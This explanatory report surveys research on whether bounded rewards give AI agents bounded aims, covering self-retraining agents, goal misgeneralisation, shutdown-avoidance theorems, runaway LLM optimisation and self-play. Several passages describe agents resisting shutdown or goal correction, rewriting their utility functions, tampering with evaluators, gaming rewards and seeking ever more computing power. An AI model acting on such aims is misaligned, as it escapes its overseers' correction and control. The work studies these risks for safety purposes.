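*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let an agent retrain its own model. The agent began as Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in a simple scaffold with two tools, for running commands and summarising its history. It could edit the scaffold, write training data and use a separate service to train the model. When it submitted a new version of itself, a controller outside its reach checked only that the new version worked before it took over. Each run was limited to ten rounds of up to three hours each.

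People told this agent, like the hyperagents, to improve itself, so it could choose only how. Under an open goal, it had to pick a direction for improvement and avoid losing existing abilities. Under a broad goal, the prompt specified reasoning, knowledge or tool use. The agent received no benchmark scores in either case, so it had to devise its own tests. Under the most specific goals, the prompt named a benchmark and the agent could ask for its score on that benchmark.

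The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three attempts at each question. For Terminal-Bench, it shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts. Each row is a single run, except the last, which combines three runs, each with a different benchmark.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | AIME 2026 (30 mathematics problems) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 computer tasks) | SimpleQA (500 factual questions) |
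|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| The named benchmark | Not tested | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

Under the open goal, the agent gained 8 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or about 16 questions, and the equivalent of one problem on AIME. It solved three fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench and answered about 24 fewer questions correctly on SimpleQA, even though it had been instructed to avoid such losses. It had no benchmark scores, so it could detect a loss only if its own tests happened to cover it.

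Naming the benchmark in the goal worked best on Terminal-Bench, where the agent reached 18.0%. On SimpleQA, the agent finished 16.4 points below its starting score, too large a drop to come from luck in answering 500 questions. On AIME, naming the benchmark did better than the open goal or the reasoning goal, but the largest gain, equivalent to five problems, came in the run about using tools, whose goal didn't mention mathematics. With one run for each goal, we can't tell how much the goal contributed to any of these differences, or whether a second run would repeat them.

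The run on knowledge came closest to recursive improvement, in which one improvement helps produce the next. The agent first changed its scaffold, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Over the same run, its score on GPQA Diamond fell by 12.2 points. The model learned from written examples, so this training didn't involve a competence reward either.

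The agent with the open goal used almost 29 of its 30 hours. It made only one accepted change, to its scaffold, and then kept testing itself and analysing its failures. It never retrained its model, although it could have.

Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, try to improve the same starting agent. Neither was consistently better at this than the agent itself. Under the open and broad goals, GPT-5.6 Sol finished each run in little more than an hour and GPT-6 Astra in four to seven hours, out of a possible 30. The number of hours used is a poor measure of how strongly a model seeks improvement, because these two models were improving another system and were told to end the run once they could justify no further change. An accepted change also ended the round, so GPT-5.6 Sol used up its ten rounds quickly by making a change in nearly every one.

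## Does a bounded training reward produce an agent with bounded aims?

The agents that chose their own goals got many of their tendencies from how companies had trained their models. An agent's aim here means the goal that best explains what it does, including in situations that training never covered. Nobody can write an aim into a neural network directly. A reward function scores behaviour, and the training program strengthens whatever in the network produced high-scoring behaviour. If two aims lead to the same actions on every training goal, they earn the same score. The ceilings calculated earlier apply only to the score, so a network that could earn at most 1 per goal might still have acquired an aim with no such ceiling, or an aim much narrower than its designers intended.

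### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

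The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, though it sometimes collected it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

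"Get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" all lead to the same actions in the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall or to keep moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. The critic, a second network that predicts future reward and helps to train the policy, gave its highest values just before the wall. Training with a reward for getting the coin had therefore left the policy with the aim of moving right and the critic with the aim of reaching the wall.

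More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

### Keys that no chest needs

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on the question of resources. Its mazes contained keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

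Suppose a test maze has ten keys and five chests. The agent can earn no more reward after opening the five chests, so five of the keys are useless, and collecting them early only delays the reward. In mazes like this, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal in training but had become an aim of its own, and the limit on the reward did not prevent this.

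Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across keys more often than it opened chests, which made keys easier to learn from. The hoarding was still limited because the agent could not make keys and the maze held a finite number.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found a similar bias in a language-model agent that had not been trained on the task. When two routes across the agent's grid were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

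### Preferences that training never called for

CoinRun and the key maze each show one mistaken aim. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such aims systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They then retrained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

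These agents had been rewarded for one object and had never had to choose between two, yet each had a largely consistent ranking of many objects. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs that had not been used to calculate them.

The ranking depended on the agent's whole history. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Agents whose goals had covered more distinct features went on to pursue more kinds of objects. Brown and Young built a simple model that tracks how much an agent values each feature as training proceeds. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for types of training sequence it had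 not been fitted to.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the images, and designers would have trouble guessing it without tests.

An autotelic agent practises a long sequence of goals, so these results suggest that early goals could shape its aims long after its goal generator has stopped producing them. But the preferences spread only to other objects in a maze. The mazes contained no resources to gather, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an aim would spread to gathering them.

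### Four aims that fit the same success

A more capable version of the robot arm might be able to pick up tools and work for an hour at a time. If it learned to move a block to any target in its box, that success would be consistent with at least four different aims.

| Aim | Why it would score well in training | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach these goals | It matches the training goals exactly | Set a target outside the box and see whether the arm ignores it |
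| Reach any goal it receives | Every training goal was one it received | Set an unfamiliar kind of goal, then set none and see whether the arm stays idle |
| Keep options open | A free gripper and a central position help with the next target | Announce that no more goals will come, then see whether the arm still gives up reward to keep its tools |
| Become more capable | Better skills earn more on later targets | Offer practice or equipment that no remaining goal needs |

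A robot arm that wanted to reach any goal it received could be given a very wide range of goals, but it would seek resources only when a goal required them. If it instead wanted to become more capable, it could keep seeking resources even when no one had given it a goal.

The tests have to rule out instrumental reasons for keeping tools or collecting resources before they can show that an agent values these things for their own sake. If more targets are coming, even an arm whose only goal is to reach them has a reason to keep its tools. The key maze was informative because surplus keys had no use.

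Training would favour some of these aims over others. The real arm's episodes last two seconds, which is too short for practice or new equipment to improve its results, so aiming to become more capable would not increase its reward. Longer episodes in which early practice improves later results could reinforce that aim.

A sufficiently sophisticated agent might also do well in training for strategic reasons. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with broad, unwanted goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high reward would then strengthen the goals that motivated the good behaviour. This argument applies only to a policy that already has such goals and understands its own training, so it does not apply to the arm, whose observations contain nothing about supervisors.

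### Inferring an aim from behaviour and from inside the network

Langosco and colleagues describe a way to calculate whether a policy is pursuing a goal. They compare how well its path is explained by treating it as an agent trying to reach some goal or as a "device" following fixed rules with no goal. The calculation for the agent explanation averages over a list of possible goals. In a small grid, one policy kept walking to where the goal had been during training. That path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. The calculation gave only a 7% probability that this policy was pursuing a goal.

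The method can find only aims that are on the list. In the grid, the list consisted of every square the policy could occupy, so "keep options open" was not a candidate. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has a similar difficulty because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent behaved optimally, saw everything and generalised perfectly, and if researchers could place it in any environment. Those conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. An agent may fail to pursue something because it lacks the skill, or may behave well because that serves another purpose.

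The researchers therefore also looked inside the model, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained small networks called probes to read information from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's estimates of where it and its destination were, and sequences of moves it was planning. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, which makes it possible to distinguish an agent that misjudges where its destination is from one that is heading somewhere else. But the researchers knew what to look for. To train a probe for "become more capable", they would need examples of activity in which a model definitely had that aim.

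### Which aims does training leave possible?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what would happen if training picked an aim at random from those compatible with it. They represent an aim as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions were the best available in the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

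The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Swapping the numbers a reward function assigns to two unseen states doesn't change how well the function fits the training, so the new function is still in the set.

The proof compares shutdown with a state that the agent can keep returning to. Let r₀ be the reward for the shutdown state, which the agent can visit only once, and r₁ the reward for the other state. Let V be the expected number of visits to that other state, with later visits discounted. If shutting down is the best choice, then

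r₀ ≥ V × r₁.

Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth r₁ and carrying on worth at least V × r₀. If V is greater than 1, carrying on is worth more. With a discount factor of 0.9, V is greater than 1 for any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and stay in for good.

If there are n such states, every aim that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour carrying on, so at most one in n + 1 compatible aims can favour shutdown. With nine states, the limit is 10%. This counting rule comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extended the earlier theorem about optimal agents to other ways of making decisions.

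This result weakens the protection that a fixed list of goals seemed to offer. The list in the arm's reward function contains no goals about a data centre. But if the arm learned a different aim that also fits its training, that aim could assign any value to the states of a data centre, and the swaps would be legitimate.

The conclusion depends on Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions that the agent learns a goal, that every compatible goal is equally likely, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the discount factor is high. Tarsney argues that theorems with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to claims about agents in general.

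The assumption that all compatible aims are equally likely fits the experiments badly. If training chose among those aims at random, an agent's preferences among new objects would be unrelated to the objects it had trained on, but Brown and Young's agents preferred objects that resembled their training goals. We therefore can't read n/(n + 1), which is a proportion of reward functions, as the probability that a real network will resist shutdown.

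Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, but the arm's standard reward is −1 for every step on which the block is out of place. An agent that had learned to treat ordinary states as negative would favor shutdown, because it would stop the losses. And if the arm could return from the new situation to its familiar table, the proof would no longer apply, because training does constrain the values of the states there.

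Even where all its assumptions hold, the theorem is only about avoiding shutdown. An agent could do that by staying in one rewarding state forever, without acquiring anything.

### Language models and targets that can be met

Some tasks require an agent to bring a quantity to a set level and then leave it there. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using four text simulations and two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per simulation. At every step, the model received the current numbers, its rewards and the full history, and replied with the amount to consume or harvest.

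In the simplest homeostasis task, the model had to keep a bodily quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned 1 point for each unit consumed, and lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target whenever that distance exceeded 10 units. A second version had two independent bodily quantities. In a third task, the model split at most ten units per step between two stores, and each additional unit in a store was worth less than the one before. In the fourth, the model harvested a crop that grew back faster when more of it remained.

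Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. When they had two, both models sometimes drove one quantity far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a step. The quantity was then almost 11,000 above its target. For that step, the model received a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000.

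In the task with two stores, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, then put all ten units into one store for the rest of the run. By the last step, ten units there earned 0.94 but would have earned 6.3 in the neglected store, and the imbalance was losing the model another 460 per step. A hint in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not eliminate the failures. In the crop task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, while GPT-4o mini harvested too little and repeated the same few amounts.

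Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates. They found the failures by reading the records of individual runs, and their tables show selected examples. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures began at different steps and affected different quantities. That is a good reason not to average the quantities, but a count of failed runs would have avoided the problem. Without one, the experiments show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

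There are several possible explanations:

- The model may copy its own recent actions. Consumption of 15, 20, 25 and 30 is an easy sequence for a text predictor to continue.
- It may fall back on the assumption that more is always better, especially when uncertain.
- Its training may have added different objectives together in fixed proportions, which often makes it best to pursue one and ignore the rest.
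- Long, repetitive tasks may push its internal activity into an unusual state.

The design suggests another explanation. The reward for consumption has no upper limit of its own, and the prompt told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", so a model that considered only that reward would consume as much as possible. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model often treated the other quantity correctly.

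Copying seems the most likely cause of the steady escalation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a related phenomenon, in which long exchanges between models settle into stable patterns whatever the topic. Removing the history would be a simple test, since Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks can be done without it. If the escalation disappeared, an aim of unlimited consumption would be a poor explanation.

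Copying is a weaker explanation for the behavior in *SimulCost* (2026), where language models chose settings for physics simulations. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model reached an accurate enough result early but kept looking for the best one, even though it had been told that every attempt added to the cost. In these cases, the model's stated purpose was to improve the result further.

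Neither experiment trained a model on a bounded reward. The limits were in the prompt, and the models' habits came from earlier training. The results suggest that describing a target as something to satisfy may not be enough to make a model stop once it reaches the target.

### Agents that want less than the reward pays for

Training can also produce an agent that pursues less than it is rewarded for. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, depending on speed. The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agents earned reward for reducing them. Like rewards for learning progress, these telescope, so they could never add up to more than 0.75 in an episode.

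Some agents had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. The best plan was to use it once or twice and still reach the goal, which was worth at least 1.46 in each of 200 sampled layouts. But agents learned to reach the goal reliably in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use, agents succeeded in every run of one version of the task.

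The agents that failed were still choosing almost at random. They had not learned the task, so it would be a stretch to say that they had become content, as the title suggests, or had learned to want only relief. Some agents with no reset action and fast-growing needs showed a clearer aim. They learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. This satisfied one need while the other two rose to their maximum, and it earned about −0.9 per episode on average, although solving the task could earn at least 0.97 in every layout. Calculating which behavior the reward makes worthwhile would not have predicted either result.

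The same gap supports a more reassuring view of competence rewards. Training strengthens whatever behavior worked, which may be a narrow habit. An agent that has learned to run to the right has no use for a faster processor, even if a better player could use one to earn more reward. The CoinRun agent's aim was simpler than the one its designers intended, and reaching the end of each level satisfied it. If most competence-trained agents are like this, they will seek less than an ideal agent would have instrumental reasons to seek.

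An agent can also form a habit of gathering a resource, as happened with the keys. Going by the explanation from Langosco and colleagues, we should expect this when gathering the resource happens often in training and reliably comes before the reward. Reaching the arm's targets involves no such step. But if nearly every goal in a goal space required the agent to obtain more computing time first, the agent might keep gathering it after its goals no longer required it. Designers could reduce that risk by including many training goals for which extra computing time was useless and gathering it lowered the reward. Surplus keys in the training mazes would have served the same purpose.

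## What would make the drive unbounded?

An agent with a finite list of goals has no reason to grow more capable once it can achieve them all. With an endless list, it might always have a reason to gather more computing power or rewrite itself, depending on how hard the later goals are, what reward they bring and which part of the system receives that reward.

### Definitions of open-endedness

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines open-endedness relative to an observer, who can be a person or a program that measures novelty. A process is open-ended for that observer if, for any time t, it produces something new to them at some later time t′.

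An open-ended process must produce infinitely many different items. By definition, a new item always comes later, however many the process has already produced, so the total eventually exceeds any finite number. XLand's formulas express only finitely many distinct goals, so they can't supply an open-ended stream of goals.

Two simple cases show how little the definition requires. In one, the goals are to count to 1, to 2, to 3 and so on. In the other, a robot has to travel at speeds that get closer and closer to its maximum. If the maximum is 10 kilometres an hour, the goals might be 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, which never repeat and never require a faster robot. An observer whose speedometer shows one decimal place would see 9.0, 9.9 and 10.0, and then no new readings. The same stream can therefore be open-ended for one observer and not for another.

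To exclude such cases, Sigaud and colleagues suggest choosing a more demanding observer, or requiring new goal spaces as well as new goals. They call a problem first-order if all its goals come from one goal space, such as positions for a block. In a second-order problem, the system also keeps producing new goal spaces, for example by moving from the block's position to the sound it makes when it falls. A second-order problem can also be trivial, because positions for one block, for two blocks, for three blocks and so on form an endless series of goal spaces.

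*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) requires both novelty and learnability for open-endedness. Let L(t, T) be an observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

- Novelty: for every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
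- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the past always helps to predict a given item.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty test, because its pictures get no harder to predict once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second test, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. Counting also fails the novelty test once the observer has worked out the rule "add one" and can predict every later goal without error.

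Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, instead define open-endedness as an agent's capacity to search everything that a small set of basic operations and rules for combining them can generate. They expect this space of solutions to be unbounded. Their definition explains how a finite machine could have endless goals, but not why a reward would lead it to pursue them. The other two definitions don't mention reward either, and Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't imply that the agent improves.

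### A list on which each goal is twice as hard

Suppose that goal n takes 2ⁿ units of computing power, so goal 1 takes 2 units and goal 10 takes 1,024. The agent starts with one unit and earns a reward of 1 the first time it achieves each goal. If the list of goals ends at goal 10, the agent can earn 10 in total, and units beyond 1,024 add no reward. If the list never ends, an agent with C units can earn a total of log₂ C, rounded down, so each doubling of its computing power lets it earn another 1, without limit.

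Each doubling also takes twice as many new units as the one before. If the agent loses 0.001 for each unit it adds, it loses 0.512 on the extra units for goal 10 and would lose 1.024 on those for goal 11, so it stops at 1,024 units even though the list of goals continues. Every doubling is worthwhile only if the loss from each one stays below 1, which could happen if the agent's machines built more machines.

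Discounting limits the agent's total reward but may not limit its drive. Suppose each doubling takes 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. The next goal is then always worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, when the agent starts work on it, and all future goals together are worth about 4.5. The agent therefore has as much reason to double its computing power after its hundredth goal as before its first. But if each doubling took twice as long as the last, the sixth would take 640 steps, and its goal would be worth only 0.002 when the agent started work on it.

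The drive also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is the agent's average success rate over the whole list, an agent with 1,024 units earns 1 on a list of ten goals. Adding goals 11 to 20 cuts the average to 0.5, and doubling the units raises it only to 0.55. On a list of a thousand goals, a doubling adds 0.001. A component that earned this reward and also controlled the list would leave the hard goals off.

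### Why easy goals pay best

If the agent sets its own goals and earns a reward of 1 for every success, new or not, it needs only two units of computing power to always earn the maximum, because it can set itself goal 1 every time.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that can replace its own utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, they prove that if the agent values the future by whatever function it will have at the time, its best choice is a function that always returns 1. Its discounted total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it make this change, after which it no longer needs to play well. It may still have a reason to protect itself, since it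 has to survive to keep collecting the score.

An agent that judges the future by its current utility function, and predicts how its later self will act, won't change that function. A game-playing agent, for example, can foresee that it would lose games if it became satisfied with any move. But such an agent may also see no value in new goals. If its function covers only goals 1 to 10, achieving goal 11 is worth nothing to it. Goal 11 can motivate it only if its current function already rewards goals that nobody has invented yet. Everitt and colleagues point out that this kind of agent also resists corrections to its goals, and that if its designers want it to learn its values gradually, it will want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning them.

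Many systems favour difficult goals over easy ones. The robot agent in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) proposes its own tasks and prefers new ones that it completes about half the time. In self-play between language models, the model that proposes tasks usually gets more reward when the model solving them fails more often.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a challenger plants bugs in software and a solver repairs them. The challenger earns the most reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. The paper argues that a clever enough challenger could hold the rate there with a test that passes or fails at random, from which the solver would learn nothing. It could also choose one kind of task and adjust a single setting, such as the length of the numbers to be multiplied. The solver will never master every length, so the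 challenger could keep earning its best reward without covering anything else. This argument is theoretical, and the paper adds that even a superintelligent challenger might not find these strategies if it were unaware of its own situation.

The multiplication case shows that an agent can be driven to acquire computing power without gaining wider abilities. Longer multiplications take more computation, so a solver that could buy processors and was rewarded for many future tasks would have a reason to keep buying processors while its skills stayed just as narrow.

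### Six conditions that have to hold together

The doubling model gives an unlimited drive only if six conditions all hold. The table shows the effect of removing one condition at a time for an agent that has 1,024 units and has achieved goal 10.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| New goals keep coming | The list ends at goal 10, and more units earn nothing |
| New goals keep getting harder | Every later goal also takes 1,024 units, so the agent achieves them with what it has |
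| The judge can tell whether the agent has achieved them | The judge accepts any claim, so the agent claims goal 11 without doubling its units |
| The agent's actions can reach resources or its own code | Goal 11 would earn 1, but no action brings it closer |
| The reward for each further goal does not shrink relative to its cost | If goal n earns 1/2ⁿ, all goals after the tenth together earn less than 0.001 |
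| The part of the system that earns the reward gains from later goals | If the policy's reward covers one short episode and doubling takes longer, doubling earns it nothing |

The fourth condition could also hold through self-modification. If an agent could rewrite its code to run twice as efficiently, it could achieve goal 11 with the same 1,024 units. One such rewrite would have the same effect as doubling its units once, so the drive would continue this way only if the agent kept finding improvements.

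Self-play between language models comes closest to meeting the first three conditions, and experiments show what happens when one is not met. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write that "in principle, nothing bounds" the learning of such systems, but that existing ones level off. They trained a solver with 7 billion parameters to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related problem. When they kept the proposer fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, which left less and less useful practice.

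The supply of usable problems can also run low when the proposer keeps learning. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) describes a run in which the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored problems until step 440 and then stagnated. In another stable run, fewer than 1% of the problems the proposer produced late in the run qualified for training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) argues that a system with no outside source of information is bound to run out, because it can only rearrange what its model already contains.

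In theory, the supply of theorems to prove can grow very fast. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model theorems as points in a network. They pair a prover with a program that proposes theorems by a kind of random walk through the network. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially. But the additional theorems aren't necessarily harder. Such systems also tend to produce artificially complex theorems, which Chen and Li try to correct.

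The reward can encourage this tendency. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded their proposer only for difficulty, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. This proposer produced more solvable problems than the full system, in which a third model, the guide, also scored each problem for relevance and clarity. But the solver's projected final success rate on the targets was lower (65.5% versus 67.1%). The gap is small, given that the projections vary by about a percentage point.

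In a similar experiment, *CompassPlay* showed a proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and rewarded the proposer for problems whose effect on the solver's training resembled the theorem's. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near copies of the theorem, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

Pu and colleagues provide the best test of the third condition. Their model wrote short Python programs and then practised predicting the output. A filter, called a gate, admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01 under all four combinations of rewards they tried. In two of these, the model earned reward when its 16 attempts at an answer agreed with one another, and it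 learned to give the same wrong answer every time. This earned it almost the maximum reward, so the reward no longer drove it to become more capable. In the other two, a program checked the answers, but the training set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the model had no stable answer to learn.

Letting a small share of faulty programs through the gate did little harm. With the agreement reward, accuracy was still 0.65 when the gate let through 20% of them, but only 0.004 when it let through 40%. Judging success is harder outside programming and formal mathematics. *SIMA 2* calls defining success for any given task an immediate challenge in open 3D worlds.

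None of these experiments met the fourth condition, because the researchers decided how large the models were and how much computation they used. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with a fixed number of parameters and fixed computation per answer can learn only so much structure from its own data, and cannot distinguish anything more complicated from noise. They conclude that both the number of parameters and the computation per answer must grow during training. If people supply that growth, the system becomes more capable without any part of it having a reason to seek more computing power.

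The sixth condition is hard to meet because different parts of the system learn from different rewards. The proposer in *Explorer-Zero* has to write longer sequences of subtasks as the solver improves, because tasks that once earned it reward become too easy. It benefits from harder goals, but it can only write tasks. The solver could use more computing power, but its reward covers only its current task. A designer could combine the two roles in one agent with a long-term reward, but that agent could earn more by setting itself easy goals unless the reward counted only goals that were new and harder than before.

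### Physical limits and finite lifetimes

Even an agent that met all six conditions could not double its computing power forever. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if each unit takes at least one atom, no agent can get past about goal 266. A drive is therefore unbounded if only physical limits can stop it. Those limits are too remote to be reassuring, since an agent with a thousand processors would have about a billion after 20 doublings.

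Growth would slow down long before it reached its limits. An agent that spreads outwards at a fixed speed can reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, so each doubling takes about 26% longer than the last. If the first took 20 steps, the eleventh would take about 200 and the twenty-first about 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 200 steps away is worth 13% of its undiscounted value, and one 2,000 steps away is worth almost nothing. Even a tiny penalty for trying to grow would then stop the agent. With no discounting, the slower growth would only delay it.

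Even a finite lifetime leaves the agent room to grow a great deal. If it lives for 1,000 steps and each doubling takes 20 steps, it has time for 50 doublings, enough to turn one unit into about 10¹⁵.

The difference between an endless list of goals and a very long one also matters less when an agent's lifetime is finite. At one goal per second, an agent would need at least six billion years to get through XLand's list. Colas and colleagues observe that realistic goal spaces can be too large for an agent to master in its lifetime, and Sigaud and colleagues accept that a process with finitely many goals may seem open-ended in that case. If the goals on a very long list kept getting harder, they could motivate an agent for its whole life, as an endless list could.

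Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their two tests only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants. For about a month of training, it kept acquiring abilities that would surprise a human observer. Then the novelty began to level off, which they attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the limited size of the agent's network. They conclude that both would have to grow for the process to continue.

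The plateau also shows a weakness in a test that Sigaud and colleagues suggest, which is to count the new goals an agent discovers or masters and extrapolate the curve. After AdA's first two weeks, the curve might not have shown that it was about to flatten.

### What a designer can withhold

Since the drive needs all six conditions, a designer can stop it by reliably preventing any one of them. Agents would still have reasons to gather resources for goals they had not yet achieved, but those reasons would run out.

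A fixed computing budget that the agent can't get around removes the fourth condition as far as resources are concerned, though the agent can still become very capable. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver that Bailey and colleagues trained had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. But its projected success rate levelled off at about two thirds of the targets. Bailey and colleagues did not vary the solver's size, so nobody knows how much of the remaining third it would have proved with a growing budget.

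People can also raise the budget themselves between training runs, which keeps much of the benefit of growth. This is safest when the agent's behaviour doesn't affect their decision. If they give more processors to agents that perform well, an agent whose reward covers several runs has a reason to seek them by performing well.

A fixed evaluator has little downside when a program can check the results. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the strictest gate for filtering out faulty programs gave the highest accuracy. When they began to let through 5% of the faulty programs after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.48 instead of 0.69. To prevent stagnation, they recommend adding tasks from outside and leaving the gate unchanged.

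More is required when success is a matter of judgement. *SCOPE* (2026) trains a challenger and a solver on tasks based on documents, and uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge also rejects poor tasks, and without that check the challenger wrote generic tasks that had nothing to do with the document. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that a frozen guide was enough to keep problems from degenerating. But they expect the hardest theorems to need a guide that learns, because the kinds of problems that are useful will change.

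However, a fixed evaluator doesn't necessarily limit the drive. The program that checks Lean proofs never changes, yet it can check proofs of harder and harder theorems as long as it has enough memory and time. To keep the third condition from being met, a designer has to limit what the evaluator can check. The designer must also prevent the agent from tampering with the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent would not change its utility function, but their proof does not cover tampering with the chess program that reports the results.

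It is harder to estimate how much denying an agent access to its own code slows its improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress slowed early when only the original agent made modifications, but the agent in RSI-Env got worse on some tests even though it could modify itself.

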